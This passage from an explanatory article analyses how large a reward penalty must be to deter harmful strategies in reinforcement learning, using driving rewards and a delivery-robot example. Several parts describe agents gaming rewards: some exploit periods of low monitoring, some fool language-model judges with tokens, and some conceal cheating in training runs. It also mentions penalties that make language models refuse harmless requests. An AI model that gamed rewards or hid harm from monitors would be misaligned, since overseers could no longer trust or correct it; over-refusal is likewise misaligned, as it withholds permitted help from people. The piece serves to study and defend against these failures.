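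Deployment needs a little more care because changing λ no longer affects a policy once training has finished. Suppose the long route carried a 3-point penalty in training, but roadworks now raise it to 12. The reward deducts 8 points for two collisions, so a policy that correctly learned the intended trade-off would take the walkway. A policy that had learned never to enter the walkway would stay harmless, but the reward did not particularly favour learning that rule.

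Other agents can also reduce the protection a penalty gives. In 49% of the collisions that Sisask and colleagues recorded late in training, one of the cars had a collision coefficient below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's coefficient made little difference, so cars with high coefficients still collided with cars that had low ones.

### What crash rate does a reward accept?

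Knox and colleagues' audit of driving rewards, released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, turns this kind of tie into a test of the reward itself. It is one of the eight checks they propose. Let S be the total reward for a successful trip, C the total for a trip that ends in a crash and P the total for staying parked. Driving and parking score the same when the probability of a crash is

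(S − P)/(S − C).

If a crash scores higher than parking, as it did under seven of the nine testable rewards, this value is above 1 and there is no tie.

The test is easy to apply to newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking earns nothing and these are the only rewards, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car hits another vehicle on fewer than 71% of trips (25/35). The threshold for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is 63%. Further rewards for speed and progress would raise both thresholds, while a penalty for jerky driving would lower them.

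These figures describe the trade-off in the reward, and a trained car may crash far less often. A crash scores 35 points less than arriving, so the car will avoid crashes that gain it nothing. But a risky manoeuvre that earns 1 extra point raises the expected reward if it adds less than 2.9 percentage points to the risk of hitting a vehicle. The method also has safety features besides the reward.

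For the car to drive only when its chance of crashing is below one in 10,000 per trip, the crash penalty would have to be about 250,000 points. No plausible safety margin on a penalty of 10 would reach that. The gap exists because a weight that produces acceptable driving in a sweep needn't reflect how much progress people would give up to avoid a crash.

Later work has mostly called for or proposed better checks, without a comparable audit of newer rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues repeated the criticism that an agent may crash into an obstacle because waiting behind it would lower its reward more, and called for a framework for validating rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by purpose. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, and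 warns that the score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### Why engineering safety factors don't carry over directly

Engineers have long used a similar ratio to handle uncertainty. US aviation rules generally require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. For the robot, the load corresponds to the extra return from harm, and the structure's strength to the expected penalty for that harm.

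A factor as small as 1.5 works for aircraft because engineers know a lot about both the loads on an aircraft and the strength of its structure. They have decades of measurements of gusts and landings, they can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, and they inspect the aircraft for damage throughout its life. Modern building codes use separate factors for loads and materials, calibrated to a target probability of failure.

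For a reward penalty, the load is the gain from the best harmful strategy, which nobody may have seen yet. A storm doesn't hit an aircraft harder because the wing has a weak spot, but an optimiser moves towards whatever the penalty fails to cover, so the load grows as the search becomes more thorough. Suppose the gains from different harmful strategies follow a bell curve around 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, and each strategy causes 2 units of harm. The best of ten strategies gains about 4.5 points on average, and the best of 1,000 gains about 6.2. The tipping point, which is this gain divided by the harm, rises from about 2.3 to 3.1 even though the available strategies haven't changed.

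Economic models of law enforcement are a closer comparison, because the people in them respond to the chance of being caught. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models a person who considers the current intensity of monitoring when an opportunity to break a rule arises. Suppose the delivery robot's chance of being detected alternates between 90% and 10%. If the robot can tell when detection is low, the penalty must exceed 15 to keep it off the walkway at those times, even though the average detection rate of 50% gives a tipping point of 3.

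### When a larger penalty is worth having

If the detector never gives false alarms and the harmless strategy really causes no harm, extra margin has no downside under exact optimisation. A designer who knows little about how much a policy can gain from harm then has good reason to choose a coefficient several times the measured tipping point.

In Sisask and colleagues' experiments, cars left the road less often as the penalty coefficient for doing so rose to 0.25, but raising it further, up to 1, brought no further reduction. They suggest that a car has little to gain from hitting the road border unless the coefficient is very low. The remaining incidents were probably failures of skill. In a separate test at maximum coefficients, about a third of the 56 failures they inspected involved cars that drove too close to the edge or clipped it while turning away.

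Agents make many such mistakes during training, and a large penalty can then teach them not to act. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained only on a penalty for collisions ended up barely moving. Another reward in its comparison, with a weight of 5 on collisions and 1 on progress, often led to overly cautious driving. Weights of that size are far too small by the audit's logic, but they already discourage driving in an agent that still crashes often.

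*RLVP* (2026) proposes rules for avoiding this trap. The reward for finishing the task should remain the main signal, and the penalty should come with a matching credit for the required action. The agent also needs to see examples of compliant behaviour, because it can't learn to prefer an action it never tries. In the paper's tests, only the full combination consistently gave high task success with almost no violations. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable.

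Earlier experiments showed that large margins also add noise to training, can make language models refuse harmless requests, and increase the reward for hiding harm from the detector. The concealed cheating in training runs at OpenAI and Google illustrates the last problem. So the worst-case coefficient is a sensible starting point only if it is well below the value at which the agent stops being useful.

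### Blocking the action or catching more of the harm

A designer who can't find such a coefficient may be able to remove the harmful option. If a barrier keeps the robot off the walkway, it no longer matters whether the shortcut is worth 3 points or 300. The barrier only prevents collisions on the walkway, so a robot that can hit people elsewhere still needs a penalty for doing so.

Ranking the objectives has a similar effect. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that when rewards have no upper limit, a large enough one may make breaking a rule worthwhile. Its agent therefore estimates reward and rule violations separately. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the most reward from among them. No gain in task reward can outweigh a violation, so there is no coefficient to set.

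However, the ranking depends on accurate estimates. A violation the detector misses counts as zero, just as it does under a penalty. And if the agent estimates 0.002 violations for delivering a parcel and 0.001 for staying put, a strict ranking keeps it in the depot no matter how valuable the delivery is.

Improving the detector lowers the tipping point itself. For the robot, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the tipping point from 15 to 3, which protects as much as a fivefold increase in the penalty and adds less noise to training. A signal that reacts before a crash can also help. In dense simulated traffic, cars trained with the reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which includes a measure of risk, collided in 38.8% of trials, compared with about 62% for two simpler versions of the reward, though they were still far from safe.

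Fixing known weaknesses is less reliable against an agent that keeps searching for new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted worthless answers containing certain tokens. After researchers retrained it on those tokens, the average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

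Random inspections can guard against weaknesses nobody has found. If an inspector thoroughly checks a tenth of the robot's shifts, and the robot can't tell which ones, p is at least 0.1 for every strategy. The walkway's tipping point then cannot exceed 15, however well the robot avoids the automatic detector. The inspections must still be frequent enough for the penalty in use. By the formula for imperfect detection, checking a fifth as often requires a penalty five times as large to deter the same strategy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, using a trusted checker on every second training step prevented the worst collapses, but using it on every tenth step did not.
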